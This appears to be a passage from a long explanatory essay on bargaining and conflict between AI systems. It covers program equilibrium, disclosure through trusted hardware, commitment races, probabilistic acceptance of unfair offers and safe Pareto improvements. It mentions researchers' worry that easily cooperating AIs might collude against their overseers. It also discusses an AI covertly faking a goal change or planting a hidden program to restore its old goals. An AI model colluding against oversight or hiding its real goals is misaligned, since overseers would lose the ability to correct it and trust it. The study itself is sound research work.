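DiGiovanni and Clifton proved a folk theorem for all games of this kind. A feasible outcome can be an equilibrium if and only if every type of every player expects at least as much from the outcome as it would get if the other players punished it. Feasible outcomes include those in which players condition their actions on everyone's secrets and on a random signal they all trust, such as a coin toss.

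The proof starts by supposing that one player submits a device that doesn't match. The other devices detect the mismatch, whatever the new device would have done. They share their secrets with each other but not with that player, and coordinate on the harshest punishment. The player then gets at most its punishment payoff, which by assumption is no better than the deal. The devices must withhold their secrets from that player because knowing them might let it avoid the punishment or exploit a weakness.

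The theorem does not require deals to be incentive compatible. The deal in the table is far from incentive compatible, since a weak B would gain 0.4 if A took it for a strong one. The economist Françoise Forges had proved a similar theorem in 2013 for devices that cannot disclose anything, and that theorem does require incentive compatibility. With disclosure, A's device responds to the type it sees and ignores what B claims. A weak B can show that it is weak or show nothing, but it cannot show that it is strong.

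This also removes the obstacle Myerson and Satterthwaite found, that efficient trade creates too little value to reward honesty. Devices that can read the true values do not have to reward it. In the standard example, they can set the price halfway between the buyer's and seller's values, which gives each side an average gain of 1/12 and never leaves either worse off than if it had walked away.

The obstacle to large mergers disappears for the same reason. If devices could verify every claim to be stubborn, each of the thousand AIs in the earlier example could receive what its independence is really worth plus about 0.2.

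DiGiovanni and Clifton also removed the need for exact copies, by building on Oesterheld's program. Their program discloses and cooperates if a simulation shows that the others would disclose and cooperate too, and with a small probability ε it does so unconditionally. A cheat can occasionally exploit this generosity. The gain from cheating is at most

u × (1/(1 − ε)² − 1)

where u is the largest payoff in the game. If u is 1 and ε is 1 per cent, that is about 0.02.

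With more than two players, each simulation starts several others, so the number of simulations could grow without limit. To prevent this, the programs use a shared random signal to all stop at the same point. The design also hides from each program how many simulations deep it is, because a program that could detect this could cooperate in the simulations and cheat in the real decision.

### Many equilibria and no rule for choosing one

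The theorem shows that good outcomes can be stable, but not that the AIs will reach them. In the prisoner's dilemma, two programs that always refuse to cooperate still form an equilibrium. In the war example, A and a strong B would both rather accept any deal that gives B a share between 0.7 and 0.9 than fight. But if A submits a device for a deal that gives a strong B 0.75, and B submits one for a deal that gives it 0.8, the devices do not match. Each device then withholds and punishes, and the two sides fight even though both would have preferred either deal.

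DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that when several outcomes are efficient and arguably fair, agents will need to coordinate on a target or be flexible about it.

Experiments by Duclaux and colleagues bear on part of this question. They let programs receive only partial information about each other, as when one AI can question another but cannot see its parameters. They then simulated a population playing the prisoner's dilemma, in which more successful programs became more common. Greater transparency increased both how much cooperation equilibria could sustain and how much the population settled on. This is mildly encouraging for disclosure, though the researchers worry that AIs that cooperate so easily might collude against the people overseeing them. Mutual cooperation is also an obvious target in the prisoner's dilemma, whereas two AIs dividing a merged agent's weights could aim for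 a whole range of splits, and each prefers a different end of that range.

### What the devices have to be able to do

The theorem assumes a common prior, meaning that A and B start with the same probabilities for each possible secret. The war example hardly depends on this, because both sides do better under the deal than in war whichever type B turns out to be. The assumption matters more for deals that one side accepts only because it expects to gain on average, since its probabilities may differ from the other side's.

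Disagreement about the disclosed facts would be more serious. If A read everything about B and still put B's chance of winning far below B's own estimate, full disclosure would not prevent a war. The theorem rules out this case by assuming that A can see B's type directly.

Devices must also bind A not to attack the weak point after it learns the location, even though it could gain 0.1 by attacking. In a merger, this commitment has to hold only until the handover is complete, because attacking B's former weak point after that would damage the successor itself.

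DiGiovanni and Clifton regard their framework as an ideal standard. In 2023 they wrote that neither human institutions nor AI systems were transparent enough, or able to make strong enough conditional commitments, to use it.

### Whether the code is real

An agent that reads another's code also needs to know that the code really controls the other agent. This problem doesn't arise in Tennenholtz's game, because the computer that compares the two files then runs them. Two AIs on their own hardware have no such computer, so A could send B the code of an honest agent while a different program controlled A's weapons.

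If A gave B direct access to its machines, B could confirm which program runs on them, but not that A has no copies elsewhere or that the program isn't a small front for a larger system. A digital signature would prove only that the file came from whoever holds the signing key, and A could sign a fake file with its own key. A trusted third party could host both AIs or vouch for them, but a major attraction of the devices is that they are supposed to work without one.

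DiGiovanni and Clifton discuss a second risk, that once B shares its source code, A may be able to extract B's secrets from it before disclosing any of its own. B might keep the code for its strategy separate from its private information and share only that code. Alternatively, both AIs could place copies of themselves in a sealed box. The copies would read each other in full, apply the devices, and report only the agreed action and whatever the devices permit. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would delete its contents.

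The box protects B's weak point, but it cannot verify that the copy inside is genuine. A weak B could send in a copy with false records of a large arsenal. To catch this, A would have to compare the copy's records with things that are harder to fake, such as the number of chips in B's data centres or the electricity they use. A would have no such outside check on B's goals.

Clifton argues that agents able to disclose conditionally would always have an efficient equilibrium available, so agents that fail to disclose must lack that ability. His essay is part of *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (2022), a sequence he wrote with Samuel Martin and DiGiovanni. The essay names three likely obstacles: an AI in a race may fall behind if it redesigns itself to be readable, the first AIs able to fight a destructive war may lack the necessary skills, and computation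 is limited.

Even a small delay could matter in a race. In the war example, the deal gives a strong B only 0.05 more than war, so B would not open itself up if doing so lowered its chance of winning by more than five percentage points.

Computational limits might persist however capable the AIs became, since a device cannot read from a file what only a long simulation would reveal.

### Tools for disclosure in 2025 and 2026

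Language models can already take part in simple versions of these games. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), models wrote programs that analysed an opponent's code and adapted their strategy to it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models as approximate readers of an opponent's program, because exact program equilibrium is hard to implement in practice. In both cases the model reads an explicit program written for the game, which is far easier than reading another neural network's parameters.

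The closest existing thing to the sealed box is a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that even the computer's owner cannot look into or alter. It can produce an attestation, a cryptographic proof that a particular program is running inside it. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) cites a finding that the equivalent protection on an Nvidia processor slowed language models by no more than 7 per cent. The paper also lists attacks that get around this protection by inferring secrets from the timing of memory use or from how the processor prepares instructions in advance.

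Attestation solves part of the fake-code problem by letting B check which program it is dealing with. It cannot show what A runs elsewhere. It also requires trusting whoever designed and made the chips, which is a problem if one of the AIs did.

In *NDAI Agreements*, Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025) apply this hardware to a commercial problem that resembles B's. An inventor has to explain an idea to sell it, but a buyer who has heard the explanation no longer needs to pay. In their model, AI agents for both sides negotiate inside protected hardware, which lets the inventor reveal everything without risking theft. They call this an "ironclad NDA" (non-disclosure agreement). They also find that if the agents make mistakes, caps on spending and minimum acceptable prices preserve most of the gains.

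In their model, the hardware cannot fully secure an invention worth more than a certain amount, and the inventor then does better to disclose only part of it. A merger puts everything the two AIs own at stake, so the temptation to break the hardware would be as large as possible. Partial disclosure might still be enough if B could reveal its strength while keeping its weak point out of the hardware.

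Schlegel and Sun consider agents that can commit to forgetting. In one of their examples, each country sends a general to inspect the other's bases, including secret weapons. The generals negotiate the outcome of the war they would have fought and then forget what they saw. Human generals cannot do this, but an AI could send a copy whose memory the hardware erases afterwards. If country A's inspector forgets where country B's weak point is, A doesn't have to promise not to attack it. This works only if the inspector really forgets, and A could cheat if the inspector sent out the location before its memory was erased.

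Protected hardware, even when it works, is useful only if the agents inside it respond sensibly to proof that they are safe. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) tested this with ten language models that played an inventor's agent answering a buyer. A judge model scored how much each answer revealed about the invention, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything. The researchers ran 2,000 trials in simulation, without real protected hardware.

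| Evidence given to the agent | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| The environment is not protected | 0.30 |
| The environment is protected, with no proof | 0.45 |
| The environment is protected, and the check passes | 0.47 |
| The environment is protected, and the check fails | 0.09 |

A failed check reduced disclosure in all ten models, by between 40 and 99 per cent compared with the bare claim. A passed check increased disclosure in seven models and reduced it in three. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 0.24 to 0.64, while GPT-4o's fell by 0.53.

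The claim alone raised average disclosure by almost half, although the agents had only the prompt as a reason to believe it. A strong B that behaved this way might reveal its weak point to any rival that called its box secure. But Bottazzi and Park treat disclosure as a sign of trust, and a model may withhold information for other reasons, such as being trained to be careful with confidential material. They began the study after a trial with the board game Diplomacy, in which language models that could negotiate in a protected setting formed fewer and weaker alliances than models that could not.

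These experiments test whether a model trusts its surroundings, not whether one AI can inspect another's parameters and establish what it wants, how strong it is or which promises bind it. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubted that independently trained networks could understand each other's commitments unless their developers had deliberately coordinated. Rival developers would have to start coordinating before their systems had anything to negotiate about.

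## Racing to commit to a demand

When DiGiovanni and Clifton's commitment devices do not match, war follows even if both sides keep their promises, because each has bound itself to terms that the other has bound itself to refuse. The same can happen to two AIs that have no private information. Binding promises can solve the problems of shifting power and hidden weak points, but they can also prevent a merger.

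### The advantage of having no choice

In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling asked how two parties settle on one division when both know the whole bargaining range. Wherever they settle, at least one of them would have accepted less, and the other knows it. Schelling found no logical reason for them to choose any particular division, so he looked at tactics, especially ones in which a party deliberately gives up its freedom to choose.

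In one of his examples, a buyer values a house at $20,000 and makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he will not pay more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would then cost him $22,000 in total, so he would rather go without the house. A seller who knows about the bet has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The tactic can fail if the seller offers the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet.

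Schelling then imagined a culture in which the words "cross my heart" make any offer final. If each side knows the least the other would accept, the first to make a firm offer wins, since the other does better to accept it than to refuse. But if they bargain by letter, and an offer binds its author from the moment of signing, both may sign incompatible offers before either letter arrives, and there is no sale. Someone who cannot receive messages has an advantage here if the other side knows it. Since no message can deter that person from committing, only the other side can avoid the stalemate.

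An AI that can rewrite its own code and show others the result can come close to binding itself to a demand. Because this commitment doesn't depend on a third party, a rival can't pay one to release the AI from it.

### Two demands of 60

Suppose A and B could build a successor worth 100, and each knows the other's strength and goals. Each locks in a demand for 40 or 60 before it sees the other's. If the demands add up to 100 or less, the AIs merge and share anything left over equally. Otherwise, the merger fails and both get nothing.

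| An AI's own demand | It gets, if the other demands 40 | It gets, if the other demands 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50 | 40 |
| 60 | 60 | 0 |

If p is the probability that the other AI demands 40, an AI expects 60p from demanding 60 and 50p + 40(1 − p) from demanding 40. Demanding 60 is better when p is above 0.8.

This game has two equilibria in which one AI demands 60 and the other 40, and each AI prefers the one where it demands 60. In a third, mixed equilibrium, each AI demands 60 with probability 0.2. Both then demand 60 one time in 25, and each AI's average payoff is 48.

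That low rate depends on each AI judging the other correctly. If each thinks the other is 90 per cent likely to demand 40, it expects 54 from demanding 60 and 49 from demanding 40. Both therefore demand 60 and clash every time, even though each reasoned correctly from its mistaken estimate. They would also clash every time if each had estimated 81 per cent.

Clashes become more likely when the two sides lose less by failing to agree. If A and B could stay separate and get 30 each, demanding 60 would be the better choice whenever p was above 0.5, and in the mixed equilibrium they would clash a quarter of the time. Each clash would waste 40 instead of 100, but the average waste would rise from 4 to 10.

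### Commitments that might not hold

Locking in a demand forever is an extreme case. In the economist Vincent Crawford's 1982 model, a bargainer can back down from a demand but loses something by doing so, and only it knows how much. According to Dutta's *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (2011), Crawford showed that the two sides can fail to agree, and that every equilibrium carries some risk of this when large losses from backing down are unlikely. This is probably because an aggressive demand is tempting when the other side would usually lose little by backing down. Both sides may then make one, and occasionally both would lose too much to back down.

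Whether bargaining is efficient depends partly on whether each side knows how much the other would lose by backing down. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) reviews later models in which both sides know this. In those models, bargaining is efficient and commitments typically affect only who gets more.

Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen (2008) found that clashes can also arise without such secrets if attempts to commit sometimes fail. In a simplified example, two AIs, A and B, divide 100, and each can try to commit to taking everything. Each attempt succeeds 80 per cent of the time. If only one AI is committed, it takes everything. If neither is, they split equally, and if both are, they get nothing.

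If B tries to commit, A expects 18 from trying too and 10 from staying flexible. If B doesn't try, A expects 90 from trying and 50 from staying flexible. Both should therefore try, whatever the other does. They then clash 64 per cent of the time and expect 18 each, but would have had 50 each if neither had tried.

If attempts to commit always succeeded, A would get nothing against a committed B whatever it did, so even a tiny cost of committing would make A stay flexible. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* draws the same contrast between certain and uncertain commitments. Perfect commitment could therefore prevent the clash, but one AI would get everything. The clash could also still happen, because in another equilibrium each AI chooses at random whether to commit. If committing cost 1, each would commit 98 per cent of the time, and they would clash in 96 per cent of cases.

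Adding more parties makes a full merger harder. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* studies groups whose members can each declare, before a vote, that they will reject any proposal below some threshold. If a proposal needs everyone's consent, an inefficient equilibrium always exists, and efficient ones exist only if the group is small enough and the declarations are likely enough to hold. Under any majority rule, including one that requires a large majority, every equilibrium is efficient, presumably because the majority can leave out a member who demands too much. A voluntary merger of every AI would need the consent of all of them.

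People do better than these models suggest. Chlaß and Miettinen had pairs of participants divide 12 euros. One player proposed a division, and if the talks failed, that player got 2 euros and the other got nothing. In one version, the responder could first commit to a minimum. A purely selfish responder should have committed to 10 euros, but most asked for about half. In another version, both players could commit at the same time, and both chose roughly equal splits. By the late rounds, pairs in both versions wasted almost no money, while pairs who could not commit still lost a significant amount.

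The participants had an obvious target, an equal split of a sum of money. Two AIs negotiating a merger might each see a different target as obvious, such as equal weights, weights proportional to computing power, or weights proportional to the chance of winning a war.

### The commitment races argument

In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo argued that AIs would have a strong reason to commit before they had thought carefully. He considered agents that judge actions only by their expected consequences and do not care how a situation came about. He calls these agents both bullies and cowards, because they will threaten another agent if they expect to profit and give in to a credible threat if resisting would leave them worse off. Concern for their reputation may restrain them, but not when the stakes are high enough. When two such agents meet, whichever commits first can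 dictate terms to the other.

An agent commits first, in the sense that matters here, if it commits before learning of its rival's commitment, even if the rival's came earlier in time. Learning about a rival can weaken an agent, since it may discover a commitment and feel bound to adapt to it. A and B would both benefit if both thought longer before committing, but each benefits by committing while it still knows little.

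Kokotajlo's main example is two AGIs that think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Years later the two meet and fight an all-out war.

Two reasonable rules can conflict. For example, suppose A and B are dividing 100 units and B has no use for more than 50.

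| Rule | A's fair share | B's fair share |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 50 | 50 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 66.7 | 33.3 |

B's limit doesn't change the Nash solution, because it only rules out divisions that the formula would not have chosen anyway. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution takes the limit into account. A could get at most 100 and B at most 50, so each gets two thirds of its maximum.

If A adopts the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and B the Nash rule, A demands 66.7 and B demands 50. Each sees the other's demand as bullying, so both punish. If they swapped rules, A would demand 50 and B 33.3, leaving 16.7 unclaimed. The danger is greatest when each AI favours the rule that gives it more, as an AI that chose its rule with its own prospects in mind would tend to do.

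One objection is that a clever AI would foresee this and choose a better commitment. Kokotajlo answers that the race pushes AIs to commit earlier than they otherwise would, when they may not yet be wise enough to see the danger.

Another objection is that threats and destructive fights are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo replies that people can seldom bind themselves as firmly as an AI could by altering its code. Some AIs might also be hard to retaliate against, or might not expect to meet others who would exploit a show of weakness. He adds that people do fight, particularly where no authority restrains them. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and he asks the reader to imagine that she could have made such threats binding.

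He called his claims "vaguely stated and weakly held" and was not certain the problem was big, though in 2020 he added that it was among the most important things to think about. The argument does not show how often the race would end in a clash, which depends on how much an AI gains by committing early, how much it would learn by waiting, and how many of its rivals fit his description.

### Changing one's goals to win a bargain

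An AI might also commit itself by changing what it wants. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, consider two agents that must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. If one rewrites its goals so that receiving less than $80 would be terrible for it, the other will probably give it $80. If both do this, they get nothing.

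An AI that changes its goals to commit to a demand benefits only if others can see the change, at least in part. It would do better by only pretending to change, or by planting a hidden program that later restores its old goals, so rivals would look for evidence that was hard to fake. The change would also have to improve the AI's prospects as judged by its original goals. An AI with no powerful rivals would have little reason to change.

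An AI could protect itself by adopting a strong aversion to giving in to blackmail, but Miller and colleagues point out that blackmail is difficult to define. An opponent who refuses to settle for less than $80 seems close to a blackmailer, while one who asks for $50 seems reasonable, as does a barista who will not hand over a coffee until the customer pays. An AI that defined blackmail too broadly would refuse ordinary deals, as in Kokotajlo's example.

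Miller and colleagues also describe a risk that arises after a merger. A paperclip AI and a thumbtack AI adopt a joint goal that weights the two products equally. They then meet a third AI that likes thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its goals.

Suppose that war would leave them 40 units of each product, and that surrender would produce 100 units of thumbtacks and no paperclips. Under the joint goal, war is worth 40 and surrender is worth 50, so they surrender. The former paperclip AI has agreed to each step and now works against its original goal.

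To prevent this, it could have insisted from the start on a clause forbidding any later change that was worse by its original goals. But such a clause is itself a commitment, and it might conflict with a third AI's rigid demand.

### Accepting an unfair offer only some of the time

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and decision theory, proposed a way to resist unfair demands without always refusing them. He described it in *planecrash*, a long work of fiction, and Mikhail Samin's *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them* applied it to AIs. An agent decides what split it considers fair. If the other side demands more than its fair share, the agent accepts with a probability just low enough that the other side gains nothing on average by demanding more.

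If an equal split is fair and the rival demands 60, the agent accepts with a probability slightly under 5/6. The rival then expects slightly less than 60 × 5/6 = 50, so it would do better to ask for 50.

| Rival's demand | Chance that the agent accepts | Rival expects | Agent expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 50 | 50 |
| 60 | Just under 83% | Just under 50 | About 33 |
| 80 | Just under 63% | Just under 50 | About 12 |
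| 90 | Just under 56% | Just under 50 | About 6 |

The agent lowers its chance of acceptance slightly more for each larger demand, so that a more unfair demand always earns slightly less on average. *Probabilistic Negotiation* quotes Yudkowsky as saying not to punish more severely because an unfair offer might be an honest mistake. People behave in a loosely similar way. According to *ultimatum game*, participants in experiments almost always accept half of a $10 prize and are more likely to reject an offer as it gets smaller.

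The rule greatly reduces the damage when two AIs disagree about fairness. Suppose each believes its fair share is 60 of 100, and A offers B 40. B thinks A deserves only 40, so it accepts with a probability just under 2/3. The merger then fails just over a third of the time, whereas it would fail every time if both AIs rigidly demanded 60.

Samin applies the same method to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. In his version, a fair result is worth 2 to each driver, winning is worth 5, and a crash is worth -100. A driver whose rival has committed to driving straight swerves 97 per cent of the time. The rival therefore gets less than 2 on average and would have done better to cooperate.

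One difficulty raised by readers of Samin's essay is that a rejected rival might make another offer. A rival that demands 90, then falls back on 50 if the agent refuses, can expect about 72, because the first demand succeeds slightly more than half the time and the rival loses nothing when it fails. Samin suggested that an agent facing such a rival should reject every opening offer and use the rule only on the final one. Another reader replied that a rival might improve its offer for honest reasons, such as having learned something new, and that refusing to listen would lose good deals.

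The rule also lacks a complete theory. *Game Theory Of Michigan Muslims* includes a passage that defends the rule as the obviously better solution but says that it relies on theorems nobody yet has the tools to prove.

### Who adapts to whom

The rule sometimes requires an AI to reject 40 when the only alternative is nothing. Updateless decision theory offers a reason to do so. An updateless agent follows the plan that looked best before it learned about its particular situation, even if another action now looks better. A plan of sometimes refusing 40 may look best beforehand, because rivals who foresee it will not demand 60. The agent does not need to commit first, because learning that a rival has already committed to 60 does not change its plan. The rival therefore gains nothing by moving first.

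One reader of Samin's essay objected that the rival can reason in the same way. It can plan to demand 60 whatever A does, because that plan looks good if most agents eventually give in. The threatener and its target each want the other to adapt. The reader accepted that some differences might favour the target, for instance if many targets cooperated, but thought that others might favour the threatener.

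Whether an AI gains from following Yudkowsky's rule depends on how many rivals adapt to it. Suppose that all rivals would demand 60 from an AI that always gave in, and that a fraction r of them would demand only 50 if they knew that it followed the rule. Always giving in yields 40. The rule yields 50 from the rivals that adapt and about 33 from the rest, so it is better than always giving in when r is above 40 per cent. If the rivals would have demanded 90 instead, it is better when r is above 10 per cent. The rule is therefore a good defence against extreme demands, even if few rivals adapt, but a weaker one against moderate demands from rivals that committed to them long ago.

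Rivals might also disguise themselves as things that cannot adapt. If an AI yields to a falling boulder but not to a threat, a threatener gains by becoming as unresponsive as a boulder. Samin answers that the AI should yield to natural boulders and resist those that someone made in order to influence it, which requires knowing where a boulder came from. Likewise, if a delegate has no authority to change its offer, the AI has to know whether someone restricted it in order to influence the AI. Schelling had noted that sending a negotiator with fixed instructions can be a powerful tactic if the other side knows that nobody can change them in time.

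Kokotajlo's essay raises another problem with updatelessness. An agent that becomes updateless makes many commitments at once, before it can work out everything that follows from what it knows. If it commits too early, its plan may be foolish, but the longer it waits, the more it learns about other agents' commitments and the more it may adapt to them.

An updateless agent's initial beliefs matter a great deal. Suppose that an updateless AI starts out 90 per cent sure that its rivals will demand 40. It plans to demand 60 and keeps to this even after finding that a particular rival has also locked in 60. The plan was the best by its original estimate, so the AI has no reason to regret it. Two such AIs would clash every time they met. Kokotajlo writes that he once resolved to be updateless himself and is now glad that he could not truly bind himself to anything.

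### Refusing to look

An AI could also avoid learning about its rival's commitment until it had made its own. A 2025 essay on artificial superintelligence (ASI), *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, argues that this removes the time pressure, because an AI only has to commit before it reads the other's commitment and can think for as long as it likes until then. On this argument, both AIs choose a demand near the middle, because each knows that the other hasn't seen its commitment either. The essay mainly concerns AIs in distant parts of the universe that learn about each other by simulation.

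The essay proposes graded punishment to keep small errors from ending in disaster. Suppose that both AIs demand 51. Each destroys whatever the other holds above 49, plus half a unit for every unit by which its own share falls short of 51. Each AI's losses lead it to punish the other a little more, until both are left with 47.

The same rule is much harsher when the demands are further apart. Two AIs that demanded 60 would get 20 each, and two that demanded two thirds would get nothing. Graded punishment therefore protects AIs whose ideas of fairness are close. It also makes a high demand less risky. In the earlier game, where two demands of 60 left both AIs with nothing, an AI had to be more than 80 per cent sure that its rival would show restraint to justify demanding 60. If a clash left each with 20, it would need to be only 67 per cent sure.

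The essay's author became less confident in the plan within days of publication. The plan works only if neither AI accidentally imagines the other so accurately that it discovers what the other will do. The author still gave the plan a 75 per cent chance of working, then reported a possibly fatal flaw.

An AI that commits blind could add an exception under which it yields to any rival that had already locked in an extreme demand without knowing about the exception. This would help the AI against such rivals and could not encourage more of them, since they did not know about the exception. But if AIs added this exception, locking in an extreme demand early and in ignorance would be advantageous after all, and the race would begin again. The author still thought graded punishment could stop a small overlap from becoming a disaster.

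A reader of the 2025 essay offered a different defence, arguing that refusing an unfair demand punishes the earlier decision to make it, even if the agent now presenting the demand cannot change. If most immovable agents were created by unfair bargainers who hid the agents' origins, others will learn to suspect all immovable agents and refuse them. The essay's author found this plausible, but it works only if the earlier decision-maker foresaw the refusal at least roughly.

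Two AIs from rival companies on the same planet would have a much harder time being blind to each other than distant strangers would, because they would probably have learned from similar data and might already know a good deal about each other's negotiating habits.

### DiGiovanni's model in two phases

Anthony DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) describes these tactics in a single model. It starts from programs that read each other, but lets the agents choose their programs at different times and in several steps. Two AIs, Alice and Bob, contest a resource. The model divides their bargaining at time T, the first moment at which each knows the single program that the other has committed to. T depends on when the AIs choose their programs and verify each other's, rather than on a set deadline.

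Before T, each AI can do three things:

- It can bind itself to a program or to limits on the program it will use, such as never accepting less than half.
- It can open or close channels through which it learns about the other's commitments.
- It can prepare, by thinking longer or by developing better ways to commit.

After T, the programs report their demands and what each AI will do if the talks fail. If the demands are compatible, the AIs divide the resource. If they have locked in incompatible demands, each carries out its fallback plan, which might be to leave the resource alone or to fight. The resource could be computing power, or it could be the written specification of a successor that the two AIs train together, in which case the model describes a merger.

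Programs can be more flexible than a fixed demand. DiGiovanni describes a program that demands everything if it can prove that the other side would eventually give in, and otherwise insists on at least half. Two copies of this program would not give in to each other, so they could settle on half each. The program would fight one that insisted on 60 per cent.

In the model, an AI might also deliberately avoid information. Suppose Alice wants to use a sophisticated program but cannot yet commit to it credibly. In the meantime, Bob might commit to a high demand, expecting her to adapt once she learns of it. By closing the channel through which she would learn of his demand, Alice shows him that she would not adapt. DiGiovanni calls this risky because Bob might do the same.

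Partial commitments could reduce the pressure to decide everything early. In the game with 100 units, an AI could bind itself to accept no less than 40 and negotiate the rest later. If both AIs did so, neither could push the other below 40, and every division between 40 and 60 would remain open. But an AI that expected its rival to stop at 40 would be tempted to commit to no less than 60.

DiGiovanni assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that the AIs have no private information. He considers only two agents at a time, so they have no reputation to protect, and he does not model the choices of their human developers. But he does not assume that the AIs maximise expected utility, share a decision theory, or will reach an equilibrium.

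DiGiovanni's largest departure from the earlier theory is to omit equilibrium. Two sides reach an equilibrium only if each predicts the other correctly or they have some way to coordinate. DiGiovanni does not assume either, because the AIs commit before T, while they are still uncertain about each other. They may never have bargained before, and they may have closed the channels that would have corrected their mistakes.

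DiGiovanni and Clifton's folk theorem identifies only which outcomes can be equilibria. In the game with demands of 40 and 60, an analyst who assumed the mixed equilibrium would predict that the merger fails 4 per cent of the time. If each AI overestimates the other's restraint, the merger fails every time, even though both know everything about each other's strength and goals.

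## Limiting the damage when demands clash

Two AIs that cannot be sure of making compatible demands can still settle beforehand what will happen if their demands clash. One possible way is a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) developed the idea for people who let others bargain for them. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) extended it to programs that read each other.

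Let p stand for the programs that the agents would have used, and U_i(p) for what agent i gets when they run. A rule f that replaces each program with a modified one is a safe Pareto improvement if

U_i(f(p)) ≥ U_i(p)

for every agent i and every possible p, with a strict gain for at least one agent in at least one case. An agreement to split the prize equally fails this test, because it hurts an agent that would have got 60 per cent.

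### Honouring a simulated war

In the first war example, A would win with probability 0.6 and fighting costs each side 0.1. Suppose A locks in a demand for 0.68 of the prize and B locks in 0.45. These add up to more than the whole prize, so they fight, which is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B. If they had both agreed to simulate the war and give the prize to the simulated winner, A would expect 0.6 and B 0.4, because each would have the same odds of winning without the 0.1 cost of fighting. The agreement has no effect if the demands are compatible.

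| A's demand | B's demand | If a clash leads to war | If a clash leads to a simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.45 | A 0.55, B 0.45 | A 0.55, B 0.45 |
| 0.68 | 0.32 | A 0.68, B 0.32 | A 0.68, B 0.32 |
| 0.68 | 0.45 | A 0.5, B 0.3 | A 0.6, B 0.4 |

The scheme can work even when no split would. In the earlier case, A put its own chance of winning at 0.9, B put A's chance at 0.6, and no division could satisfy both. But A would expect 0.9 from a simulation and B 0.4, each 0.1 more than from war, so both would prefer the simulation to war. They need to agree only that the simulation is fair, even if they disagree about who will win. DiGiovanni and colleagues describe a variant that replaces the war with a lottery, but the two sides must first agree on A's chance of winning.

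The defender of rational AIs in the 2017 LessWrong discussion had proposed much the same thing, suggesting that the AIs could fight a real war over 1 per cent of the universe as an alternative to simulating one. If the cost of war shrank in proportion to the battlefield, each side in the example would lose 0.001 instead of 0.1. With a small real war, the AIs also wouldn't need to trust a simulation, though it might not show who would win a large one. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between AIs, cites single combat as a historical precedent.

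A simulation is only as accurate as the information the parties put into it, so each side must reveal its real forces, including any weak points. The loser must also be unable to back out. The 2017 proposal left open whether the AIs would still make the same demands once a clash did little damage.

### Delegates who treat a harmless clash as a war

Oesterheld and Conitzer avoid this problem by having someone else do the bargaining. In their example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert with large oil reserves, and each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand it. If both send armies to claim it, they fight and each get −3. If only one does, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If both hold back, each gets 1. Neither parliament can predict what the commissions will do.

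The parliaments can tell the commissions to send only a political leader, without an army, and to treat a clash between leaders as if it were worth −3. The commissions then face the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same choices. But when both demand the desert, no war follows and each country actually gets 1. Each instruction takes effect only if the other country gives a matching one, since otherwise an army could be sent against a leader.

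If the commissions played the game's symmetric equilibrium, each would demand the desert a quarter of the time and they would clash one time in 16. The new instructions would then raise each country's average from 0.75 to 1. The parliaments don't need this estimate to prefer the new instructions, because they gain whenever there would have been a war and lose nothing otherwise. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025), a paper on the same framework, points out that this is unusual. Normally, whether two people should play Chicken or take $5 each depends on how they would play Chicken.

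The argument assumes that the commissions never choose an option that is worse than another in every case, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that the first assumption becomes implausible if the commissions can make binding commitments of their own or delegate further. AI delegates could probably do both.

AIs that bargain for themselves know when a clash is harmless, so instructing them to treat it as a war would not work. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, keep the stakes real without wasting the loss. In their version of Chicken, if both players dare, they crash and get −9 each. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both swerve, they get 3 each. The payoffs add up to 6 in every outcome except the crash.

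The players write "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper and reveal their choices at the same time. They never crash, because whatever they wrote, they carry out an outcome worth 6 in total and make payments until each has the payoff their choices call for. If both wrote "dare", each must end up with −9, so together they pay 24 to an outsider who bought the right to this money before the game. Their incentives are the same as in the original game, and they keep the price the outsider paid. If each dares one time in six, as in the mixed equilibrium, both dare one time in 36, so the right is worth 24/36, or about 0.67, which gives each player about 0.33.

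Two AIs disputing the terms of a merger would probably have to sell this right to another AI, which would profit if they clashed. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that the buyer cannot influence the game, which would be hard to guarantee. They also suggest that two pairs of players in unrelated disputes could swap their rights, so that nobody would have to estimate the chance of a clash.

### Surrogate goals

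A threat can also do harm without any clash between demands for shares. Suppose B threatens to destroy A's paperclip factories unless A hands over 20 units. If B carried out the threat, A would lose 100 units and B would lose 5. If A gives in 70 per cent of the time, B expects to gain 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 5 = 12.5 units, and A expects to lose 14 in concessions and 30 in destroyed factories.

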